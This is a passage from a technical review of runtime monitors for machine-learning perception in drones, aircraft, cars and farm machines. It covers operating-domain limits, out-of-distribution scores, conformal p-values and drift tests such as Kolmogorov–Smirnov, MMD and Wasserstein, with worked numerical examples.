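Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combined limits on operating conditions and image properties in a monitor for a drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its detector looked for people on the landing site. If any limit was broken, the monitor marked the detector's output as untrustworthy. The permitted conditions were a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10° of vertical. The researchers based these values on the available training data and their own judgment. From higher up, a person covers fewer pixels, and at high speed the image may blur.

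In October 2022 the researchers made twelve flights, using mannequins in place of people. Six flights broke a limit on purpose: one at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, two with the camera tilted by 45° and two at 15 metres per second. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images, which contained 684 objects to detect.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only images within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

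The limits clearly separated easier conditions from harder ones. They may not be set at the best values, because no flight was planned for a height between 50 and 80 metres, and the detector might still work well at 55. The improvement depends on how many images break a limit. Half the flights broke one here, but on an ordinary day the share would be much smaller.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, within the limits on height, speed and camera angle. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to their values on normal flights. Only the edge value revealed the tape. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the flights within the limits, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two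 groups.

The researchers found this gap by analysing the recordings afterwards, and they tested only one kind of fault. Other faults can have the opposite effect on the edge value. Noise from a damaged sensor, for example, raises it by making neighbouring pixels differ.

### Permitted values in bad combinations

Separate ranges for each value form a box that permits every combination of values within those ranges, which can include conditions that nobody would have approved. For example, a drone's camera needs a longer exposure in dim light. At 10 metres per second, the drone moves 20 centimetres during a 20-millisecond exposure, which is almost half the width of a person seen from above, but only 2 centimetres during a 2-millisecond exposure in sunshine. The detector may cope with fast flight in sunshine and with hovering in dim light, but a box that permits both also permits fast flight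 in dim light.

EASA's definition of an ODD allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For example, the newer landing cone of Bougacha and colleagues allows less roll closer to the runway. It has a separate box for each of the three distance bands, so the monitor can reject a 30° roll just before landing. A single box wide enough for the far part of the approach would accept that roll.

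A polytope is a region with flat sides, described by linear inequalities of the form Ax ≤ b. Unlike a box, it can limit combinations of variables. In the drone example, engineers could require that the speed in metres per second plus the exposure in milliseconds be at most 20. This permits hovering with a long exposure and fast flight with a short one, but rules out fast flight with a long exposure, which would blur the image. Engineers can verify such a rule almost as easily as a box. However, a convex polytope can't have dents or holes, so one that covers two separate groups of permitted conditions also includes everything between them. Several polytopes together can exclude that gap, but engineers have to work out where to place each one.

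Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the region directly from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition xᵢ serves as an anchor. The affinity of a new condition x to this anchor is a number between 0 and 1:

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) )

The matrix Σᵢ determines how far the anchor's influence reaches along each parameter. The overall affinity combines all N anchors:

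α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) ⋯ (1 − α_N(x))

A condition one width from a single anchor has an affinity of e^(−1/2), or 0.61. If it is one width from two anchors, its affinity is 1 − 0.39², or 0.85. The widths are set by the spacing of the data. In a well-covered area, an anchor's width approaches √(ln N) times the median distance between neighbouring anchors, or about 2.6 times for 1,000 anchors. Isolated anchors have smaller widths. If engineers have examples of forbidden conditions, the method reduces the widths of the most influential anchors until the affinity at every such example is below a chosen cap.

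A condition counts as permitted if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers choose an acceptable share ε of false rejections and compute the affinities of n held-out permitted readings. The threshold is the kth-lowest of these affinities, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 readings and an ε of 1%, k is 10. A new reading from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that its affinity falls below the threshold is at most 1%.

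In simulations with a target false rejection rate of 1%, Christensen and colleagues measured rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. With a 10% target, the rates were close to 10%. The guarantee requires that the order of the readings carries no information, which is not true of consecutive video frames. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many forbidden conditions the monitor accepts.

The researchers compared their method with the convex hull, the smallest convex polytope that contains all the anchors. They used 1,000 anchors from artificial regions whose shape they knew. The scores below are the area that the estimated and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

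| True region | Convex hull | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.488 | 0.855 |
| Curved band | 0.338 | 0.775 |
| Ring | 0.898 | 0.892 |

The hull scores well on the ring only because the hole is small. It accepts every point in the hole, whereas the kernel method's errors lie in a thin band along the edges.

Christensen and colleagues also used recorded data from a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. They defined a forbidden zone in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in this zone, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%. When they added examples from the zone as forbidden conditions, the kernel method wrongly accepted 0.55%.

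With all 622,110 anchors, nearly every condition the method accepted was inside the known ODD, but it accepted at most 63% of the permitted test conditions because the recordings never reached large parts of the ODD. The choice of threshold can also matter a great deal. In an artificial example with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true region.

The aviation data were positions, speeds and times, so the results don't show how well the method would work on image properties. A region built from recordings shows where data exist, not necessarily where a system is safe. If drivers often recorded a dangerous condition and nobody marked it as forbidden, the monitor will permit it. When engineers know the rule, as with the landing cone, writing it down is safer. The kernel method is more useful when they have plenty of data but no clear idea of how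 the conditions interact.

### Image quality on farm machines

Brightness and height are only indirectly related to whether a perception system will work. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, December 2025) instead sets a limit on an estimate of how confident one can be that the system will do its job safely. Its image quality safety model, for cameras on highly automated farm machines, makes this estimate for each image and classifies the image as unsafe for automated operation if the confidence is below a "minimum performance threshold". "Safety of the intended functionality" means avoiding hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses an obstacle in fog.

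The test set contained 1,592 images, some clear and others dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. The model classified between 97.6% and 98.9% of them correctly, making 18 to 38 errors. Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a clear image and accepting a foggy one, although only the second error could lead a machine to drive into an obstacle.

The share of unsafe images also affects how often a rejection is wrong. Suppose 1% of the images in a field are unsafe and the model misjudges 2% of both safe and unsafe images. Out of 10,000 images, it would correctly reject 98 and wrongly reject 198, so about two in three rejections would be wrong.

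### Predicting an exit from the permitted conditions

A limit that triggers only after the vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD) may not allow enough time to respond. Engineers can add warning bounds, but these work only if the engineers know which values to watch. A learned monitor can instead use recent readings to predict that the system is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

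The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes one way to train such a monitor. Researchers treated an existing system as a black box and ran it in a simulator to find out where it worked. They used the results to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about measured values. To make the tree predict failures, engineers can label each moment of a simulated drive by whether the system failed within the next few seconds. They can then search for drives on which the tree is wrong, add these to the training data and retrain it. The tree can learn only from failures that the simulator reproduces.

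Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used decision trees to refine limits for a self-parking car. They started with fixed categories, such as light rain (below 0.25 cm per hour) and the most severe fog (visibility below 60 metres). They then learned more specific boundaries from simulated drives, including combinations of lighting, fog, sun angle, speed and rain.

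Some of the resulting rules contradict each other. Two rules set the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, but one puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. A car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather within those limits would satisfy both rules. Engineers can at least find such a contradiction by reading the rules, which they could not do if a neural network's parameters encoded the same boundaries.

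### Conditions no sensor measures

An ODD can include conditions that the vehicle cannot check. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the example of cobblestones, which an ODD can specify but a sensor may have trouble telling from concrete. Cloud cover and "urban environment" are also hard to measure. Engineers can define some conditions through simpler measurements. For example, they can define light rain by drop size and rainfall rate. For other conditions, they may need outside information, such as data from a weather service.

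Limiting where a system operates can also limit the conditions it encounters. The drone team used geofences, virtual boundaries on a map, to keep the aircraft over an airfield with a fairly uniform background. This made trees, streets and parked cars unlikely to come into view, although nothing on board checked for them.

Dario and colleagues' monitor covered only the landing cone, so it did not check for clear daylight or a fully visible runway. Runway visibility would be hard to check even with better records, because a patch of cloud could hide the runway. The obvious method is to look for the runway in the image, but that is the task of the detector that the monitor is supposed to check.

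Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that a system can't safely use its machine-learning component if no sensor can determine a condition, or if the sensor has failed. A monitor therefore has to treat "unknown" as outside the ODD. Whether it does can depend on how a rule is written, because in many programming languages any comparison with a missing number counts as false. If the height is missing, a rule that raises an alarm when the height is above 50 metres won't trigger, but a rule that raises an alarm unless the height is between 20 and 50 metres will.

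## Measuring how far one input lies from the training data

Limits on height, speed or brightness cover only the properties engineers thought to measure, so a truck lying on its side can pass all of them. To catch such a scene, a monitor needs a score that reflects the content of the whole image. Researchers usually get this score by comparing the image, or the values a network computes from it, with many training examples. The score should be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. As with other scores, the alarm threshold comes from held-out reference images.

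### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that engineers train to copy images through a bottleneck. Its encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as sky above road. It should therefore copy an image without those regularities badly. If the image has d pixel values xⱼ and the copy has values x̂ⱼ, the score is the average squared difference:

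s(x) = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

This method needs no labels or access to the perception model, but it gives every pixel the same weight. A dog that fills a 40 × 40 pixel square covers 0.17% of a 1280 × 720 image, so even if the error there is ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 1.6%. The score also depends on how detailed an image is. Thick fog is smooth and easy to copy, so a foggy image can have a smaller error than a sunny street full of leaves, even if the training data contain no fog.

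*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) adds that reconstruction error is less reliable for unusual images near the edge of the training distribution. Cheng and colleagues describe an older detector in which a separate classifier combines this error with the perception network's features and output probabilities. Engineers have to train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar images, so it may miss kinds they didn't collect.

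### Mahalanobis distance

This score uses a perception model's internal features. Let z be the list of features for a new image and μ the average list for the training images. The ordinary distance between z and μ ignores the fact that some features vary more than others and that many vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With a single feature, D is how many standard deviations the input is from the average.

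Suppose a model has two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so in most training images both are high or both are low. One new image has the features (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Both are 2.83 from the average in ordinary distance, and neither has an extreme value on either feature. But for (2, 2), D² is (4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19, or 4.2, so D is 2.1. For (2, −2), D² is (4 + 4 + 7.2)/0.19, or 80, so D is 8.9. If the features follow a normal distribution, about one familiar image in eight is at least as far out as the first image, and practically none is as far out as the second.

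The method can fail when the training data form separate groups. Suppose day images cluster around (0, 0) and night images around (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average of all the images is (5, 0). An image at that point has a distance of 0, even though no training images are there, while a typical day image has a distance of about 1. Computing a separate average for each class and using the nearest one helps if the groups match the classes, but day and night usually don't correspond to classes.

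Long feature lists also make Σ hard to estimate. With 2,048 features, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If the sample is small, some combinations of features will appear to barely vary, and Σ⁻¹ turns tiny deviations in those combinations into large distances. Engineers can reduce this by blending Σ with a simple matrix that treats all features alike.

The layer where distances are measured also affects how well they identify unknown objects. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) found that distances separated these objects best just before the layers that serve only the detector's known classes. Those later layers are not trained to keep information about other objects. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reports a similar result for lidar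 detectors, where activations from earlier layers revealed missed objects better than those from the final layer.

The features can also come from another network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses large pre-trained image models and estimates how densely the training data fill each part of their feature space. This outperformed existing methods at identifying unfamiliar inputs. Using a separate network also lets engineers retrain the perception model without changing the monitor's features.

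### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the features of all reference images and measures the distance from a new image to the closest ones. The score is often the distance to the kth-closest image, for example the fifth. In the day-and-night example, an image at (5, 0) is roughly 5 away from both groups, while a typical day image has neighbours well within 1. The score is therefore high in the gap between the groups, which the Mahalanobis distance misses. The method also doesn't require the data to have a particular shape.

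The nearest-neighbour distance is less reliable when the reference data covers conditions unevenly. If the reference has thousands of city images and only 30 from mountain roads, an ordinary new mountain image will be far from its neighbours and may trigger an alarm. One odd image in the reference can also make similar images look familiar. Setting k above 1 prevents this for a single odd image but doesn't help much with video, because a few seconds with a dirty lens can add dozens of nearly identical frames. The monitor also has to store and search the whole reference, or a compressed version of it, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only averages and a matrix.

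### Boxes and patterns of activations

Distances need a threshold, but engineers can instead record which internal values occurred in training and reject everything else. In the simplest version, the monitor stores the smallest value mᵢ and the largest value Mᵢ of each neuron i in one layer. It accepts an input only if every neuron's value vᵢ satisfies

mᵢ − δ ≤ vᵢ ≤ Mᵢ + δ

where δ is a small margin. Together these ranges form a box around the training data.

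A few ordinary inputs will still fall outside the box. If a new input comes from the same source as 9,999 stored ones, the chance that it has the highest or lowest value for a given neuron is 2 in 10,000. With 100 neurons and no margin, the box could reject up to 2% of ordinary inputs. One variant therefore raises an alarm only if several neurons have values out of range.

A box also contains a lot of empty space. In the example with two correlated features, if both range from −3 to 3 in training, the box accepts (2, −2) although no training image is near it. Cheng and colleagues describe an extension that clusters the training features and draws a smaller box around each cluster. Outliers can make even these boxes too large. Guérin and colleagues found that misclassified training images were often outliers, so they built boxes only from correctly classified images. Across 54 test scenarios,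 the average share of errors the monitor caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while the average share of its alarms that were real errors stayed at 0.68.

Another method records only whether each neuron is on or off. Four neurons might give the pattern 1011 for one training image and 1001 for another. If a new image gives 1111, that pattern did not occur in training, but it differs from 1011 in only one position. Engineers choose how many differences to allow. They usually need to allow some, because 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns and even a large training set covers very few of them. The method ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so a value far above any in training still counts as "on".

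With a box, unlike with the other scores, engineers can sometimes prove that no combination of values inside it makes the rest of the network produce a specified dangerous output. The proof applies only when the values are inside the box, which the monitor checks on every input.

### Turning a score into a p-value

A reconstruction error of 0.03 or a distance of 8.9 means little on its own, so engineers might set a limit three standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them fall within that limit. Scores often aren't normally distributed, though, and for an arbitrary distribution the limit is only guaranteed to include at least 89% of them.

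A conformal p-value avoids the problem by using only the rank of a score. Given n reference scores s₁ to sₙ, where larger means less familiar, a new input with score s has the p-value

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

With 999 reference scores, the denominator is 1,000. If four of them are at least as large as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none are, p is 0.001, the smallest possible value. A monitor that raises an alarm when p is at most 0.01 does so when nine or fewer reference scores are at least as large as the new score.

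The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument that Christensen and colleagues used for their affinity threshold. If the new score and the reference scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds for any score, even a random number, although a random number would detect only 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

The added 1 counts the new input itself. Ramakrishna and colleagues leave it out, so an input that scores higher than every reference image gets a p-value of 0. With their 2,000 reference images, the omission barely changes a decision about one frame, but a p-value of 0 causes problems for methods that accumulate p-values over time.

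For a long sequence, the guarantee is much weaker. At ten frames a second, a threshold of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one would require a threshold of 1/36,000, and p can't be that small with fewer than 35,999 reference scores.

The 1% is also an average over all the reference samples engineers might have drawn, but in practice they draw one and keep it. If its 999 scores happen to be unusually low, the threshold will be too low for every later frame. For 95% of possible samples, the long-run false alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or roughly 170 to 620 false alarms an hour.

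Because video frames aren't exchangeable, false alarms tend to come in bursts. A dark underpass, for example, can produce 30 unusual frames in a row. The guarantee also doesn't cover how likely an alarm is when a new input comes from a different source.

### Naming the cause of an alarm

An alarm is more useful if it indicates why the input is unfamiliar. If heavy rain is the cause, for example, a car might switch from cameras to radar. Ramakrishna and colleagues built a monitor that identifies the responsible feature and tested it on a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. The car's steering network had earlier driven it into a wall when the rain was heavier than in the network's training data.

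The monitor uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder describes each number in the bottleneck, called a latent variable, by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training pulls these towards 0 and 1. The monitor scores an image by how far the variables depart from those values:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

When σ is 1, this is 0 if μ is 0 and 4.5 if μ is 3. The researchers also gave extra weight to this pull during training, which encourages different variables to respond to different features of the image.

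The experiment used eight generated scenes of 750 images each, with varying amounts of rain and brightness. The training set had 4,000 images and the reference set had 2,000. Of 30 latent variables, the five that responded most to changes in rain or brightness were selected. The variable most sensitive to rain became the rain indicator, and another became the brightness indicator.

When the rain in a test scene rose from 40% to 60% of the simulator's scale, beyond the training range, the overall score and the rain indicator both triggered alarms, but the brightness indicator did not. In a scene with excessive brightness, the brightness indicator triggered instead. On an unfamiliar road in normal weather, only the overall score triggered an alarm, which correctly suggested a cause other than rain or brightness. These alarms used evidence accumulated over 20 frames.

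Ramakrishna and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97% for the five selected variables. Versions that used every latent variable reached at most 90%. On the unfamiliar road, the monitor had a precision of 46% in identifying that neither rain nor brightness was responsible, compared with roughly 1% for alternatives based on reconstruction error or one-class classifiers. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so the 46% may be recall, but this doesn't affect the F1 score.

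The test used only five 20-second scenes in one simulated town, with the car moving at 0.5 metres per second. The researchers could also vary rain and brightness separately, whereas real rain usually darkens the scene. Even so, the indicators did not fully separate the two, since the brightness indicator was also the second most sensitive variable to rain. Real datasets often don't record how heavy the rain was, which makes it harder to find a suitable indicator.

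### Unknown objects on the road

A score for the whole image can miss a small unknown object, so Lee and colleagues score each box that an object detector draws. Their method, PLUM, needs no extra training. It averages 2,048 features inside the box, scales them to a fixed length and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class. In one example, a detector with no class for giraffes labelled a giraffe as a horse with 0.96 confidence. PLUM gave the giraffe a p-value of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

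The method compares each box only with reference boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. Otherwise, a car cut off by the edge might look unfamiliar just because part of it is missing. The researchers illustrate the benefit with artificial data in which small and large boxes have very different normal scores. Comparing each size separately raised the AUROC from 71% to 92%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. But grouping the boxes leaves fewer reference boxes for each comparison. PLUM has eight groups, so 999 reference boxes spread evenly would leave about 125 in each, and no p-value could be below about 0.8%.

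With the driving dataset BDD100K as the familiar data, PLUM reached an AUROC of 95.1% against objects from MS-COCO and 97.5% against objects from OpenImages. These were the best results among the compared methods that used no external model. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in every group, even though the reference boxes came from the detector's training images, for which the conformal guarantee may not hold.

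The known and unknown objects came from different image collections, so a score could separate them partly by photographic style. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which an earlier method lost most of its advantage when both kinds of object came from the same collection. They propose checking the score on boxes that contain only background, where a good score should not differ between the collections. PLUM also can't flag an unknown object if the detector draws no box around it.

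### Unfamiliar successes and familiar errors

Guérin and colleagues object that all such tests measure unfamiliarity, when a monitor should prevent the system from acting on wrong outputs. They argue that unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute for error, as shown by the brightened photographs that their network still classified correctly and by its errors on ordinary images. They also consider "unfamiliar" too vague to test properly, since each researcher decides which images count.

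To test how well rejecting unfamiliar images catches a network's errors, researchers simulated a perfect monitor that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They combined two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new classes, altered images such as blurred ones, or deliberate attacks. Even with new classes, which should suit such a monitor best because the network can't classify them correctly, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. All the missed errors were on familiar images. The monitor missed more errors with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

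The size of this gap depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every image of a new class. In a test with 1,000 of each, it makes 1,060 errors, and a monitor that flags all the new-class images and no others catches 94% of them. If the test has 1,000 familiar images but only 50 of new classes, the network makes 110 errors, and the same monitor catches 45%. New classes are presumably rare on a real road, so most errors there could occur on familiar inputs.

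The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed when they were scored on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a monitor by its AUROC on unfamiliar images may therefore pick the wrong one. The experiments used small photographs with one label each, so the figures don't apply directly to driving, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of image.

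### Guarding a design assumption

An input check arguably doesn't need to predict errors. Before a system goes into service, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough, using evidence from tests under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe monitoring as a way to ensure that design-time assumptions, such as these conditions, remain valid in operation. On this view, an alarm means that the test results no longer apply, even if the model's output is correct.

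Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, turn this idea into two requirements. The monitor should accept only inputs within the specified operating domain, and developers should show that the model's error rate on accepted inputs is below a stated limit. They can test the error rate with labelled data. For example, 3,000 independent accepted images with no errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The first requirement can be impossible to meet if the domain is badly chosen. If a car may drive only in Munich, a monitor is unlikely to tell Munich's streets from those of another German city.

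Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, accept both positions but apply each to a different kind of monitor. Checks on the image itself guard against unfamiliar data. Scores based on the model's internal features, such as Mahalanobis distances and activation boxes, mix information about the image with the model's interpretation of it, so these scores should be judged by the errors they catch. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* goes further and proposes discarding an output whenever the features it normally depends on are missing.

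The runway experiment shows how differently the two kinds of monitor behave. These figures follow from the results that Dario and colleagues report for their limits on four image properties and for boxes around the detector's internal values:

| Test images | Monitor | Share rejected | Error rate on rejected images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Image properties | 19% | 21% | 20% |
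| Unaltered | Activation boxes | 11% | 38% | 18% |
| Heaviest noise | Image properties | 100% | 82% | None accepted |
| Heaviest noise | Activation boxes | 13% | 36% | 89% |

On unaltered images, the image-property check hardly separated errors from correct outputs, as expected from Guérin's objection. With heavy noise, however, it rejected every image, while the activation boxes accepted most of them despite an error rate of 89%. One likely reason is that the boxes monitor only runways the detector reports, so they may have nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely.

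False alarms are still a drawback, even if one accepts this reply. In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on 71% of images, and the image-property check rejected 94% of the images it got right. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these conditions are relatively rare, but how rare they are depends on the airport. The reply also assumes that the model performs well in the conditions the monitor accepts. This runway detector made errors on about a fifth of the images that the check accepted, so keeping it within familiar conditions would not be enough to make it safe.

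## Comparing a window of recent inputs with the reference data

In the earlier dusk example, no single frame looked unusual, but the last 64 frames had an average brightness of 90, compared with 120 in the reference data. The brightness of reference frames has a standard deviation of about 20, so about one in 15 has a brightness of 90 or less. But the average of 64 independent frames has a standard deviation of 20/√64, or 2.5, so an average of 90 is 12 standard deviations below the reference average.

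A window of frames can also reveal a change in proportions. If 5% of the reference frames contain a cyclist, a single frame with a cyclist is not unusual. Three such frames in a window of 64 are also normal, but 30 would suggest that cyclists have become more common in the inputs.

This kind of drift test is called a two-sample test. It measures the difference between the window and the reference data as a single number. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability of getting a number at least that large by chance is at most a small threshold α, often 5%.

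### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two cumulative curves. One is the reference curve Fₙ(x), the share of the n reference scores that are no larger than x. The other, Gₘ(x), is the same curve for the m scores in the window. The test uses the largest vertical gap between them:

D = maxₓ |Gₘ(x) − Fₙ(x)|

Suppose the dusk frames have an average brightness of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. At a brightness of 104, the window's curve is at 92% (59 of 64 frames) and the reference curve is at 21%. This gap of 0.71 is the largest at any brightness value.

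For large samples, the monitor raises an alarm if

D > c(α) √( (m + n) / (mn) ), where c(α) = √( −½ ln(α/2) )

At the 5% level, c is 1.358. With 10,000 reference scores and a window of 64, the square root is 0.125 and the critical value is 0.17. A window of 1,024 lowers the critical value to 0.045. As the window grows further, the critical value approaches 0.0136, the DKW error of the reference scores.

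The same critical values apply to brightness, a Mahalanobis distance or any other continuous score. However, Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) explain in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that the critical values of some related statistics depend on the unknown distribution of the data.

The KS test is best at detecting a shift of the whole distribution. If brightness is normally distributed and every frame darkens equally, the true gap reaches 0.045 at a shift of about 2 levels and 0.17 at about 9 levels. A change in spread has less effect. If the average stays at 120 and the standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40, the gap is 0.16, so a window of 64 frames may or may not trigger an alarm. If three of the 64 frames turn completely white, the gap grows by at most 0.05. A hard limit on single frames would catch the white frames immediately.

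Small distribution shifts can still matter. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) simulated a learned traffic-light controller and found that a KS distance of 0.02 could accompany about 50% more travel time. A camera monitor with 10,000 reference scores would need a window of about 8,600 frames, or almost five minutes at 30 frames a second, to bring its critical value down to 0.02.

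### Maximum mean discrepancy

The KS test handles one score at a time, so it can miss a change in how scores combine. Suppose half the reference frames are bright with many edges, as on a clear day, and the other half are dark with few edges. In a recent window, half the frames are bright with few edges because of glare, and half are dark with many edges because of city lights. Brightness and edge count are each high in half the frames of both samples, so a separate KS test on each score shows no difference.

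The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the scores together. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two frames. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical frames and approaches 0 as they get further apart. For m recent frames x and n reference frames y, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give this estimate:

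MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. If the samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for random variation, which can make the estimate slightly negative.

In the glare example, let 1 stand for a high score and −1 for a low one, and let σ be 4. The reference frames are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the recent ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In a large sample, two frames from the same group are identical half the time and otherwise have a squared distance of 8, so their average similarity is (1 + e⁻²)/2, or 0.57. Frames from different groups always have a squared distance of 4, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.74, or 0.40.

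The monitor can use a permutation test to check whether an MMD value is unusually large. It pools the window and reference frames, then repeatedly picks 64 at random as the window and recomputes the MMD. The p-value is the share of all MMD values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this guarantee, such as a polynomial kernel mentioned by Gretton and colleagues that can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails. In practice, the Gaussian kernel's width σ matters too. If it is very small, almost no two frames count as similar, and if it is very large, the test mostly compares averages. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the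 median distance between frames.

MMD can use a network's internal features, so it may detect changes that don't affect the final score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore describes both a KS test on a classifier's scores and an MMD test on its internal features. However, a large MMD doesn't directly indicate which feature changed. Partly for this reason, *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) instead uses a KS test or a Wasserstein distance for each feature.

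### Wasserstein distance

For a single score, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |Gₘ(x) − Fₙ(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance that scores in one sample would have to move to match the other sample. It has the same unit as the score, which makes it easier to interpret than a KS gap. For the dusk frames, W is about 30 brightness levels.

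The KS test mostly responds to how many frames have changed, while the Wasserstein distance also reflects by how much. If 5% of frames darken by 10 levels, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and if they darken by 100 levels, it is 5. The KS statistic can't exceed 0.05 in either case. This sensitivity also makes the Wasserstein distance vulnerable to single faulty frames. In a window of 64 frames, one frame that jumps from 120 to 255 adds about 2 levels to the distance.

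With several features, W is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the estimate then improves slowly as frames are added. With n frames and d features, where d is at least 3, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so with ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many frames. The rate at which the MMD estimate's error shrinks doesn't depend on the number of features. Long feature lists can still be a problem for MMD, however, because irrelevant features can make the true discrepancy smaller.

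A sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto many lines and averages the one-dimensional distances between them. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) combines this distance with a permutation test and proves that the false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for samples of any size, provided the samples meet the test's assumptions.

### Training a classifier to separate the samples

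Another approach is to train a classifier to tell recent frames from reference frames. If it does so better than chance on frames it has not seen, the distributions differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. Engineers take equal numbers of reference and recent frames, label the reference frames 0 and the recent frames 1, mix them, and split them into a training set and a test set. They train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set. If the distributions are the same, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution.

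With 64 recent and 64 reference frames, half of them used for testing, the classifier must label at least 40 of the 64 test frames correctly (62.5%) to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 1,024 of each, about 53% is enough.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the chance of detecting a change. A classifier whose true accuracy is 60% would raise an alarm about 48% of the time with 64 test frames and 94% with 256. More test frames make the result more reliable but leave fewer for training. The method is a poor fit for short windows because a flexible classifier needs many training frames to find a subtle difference.

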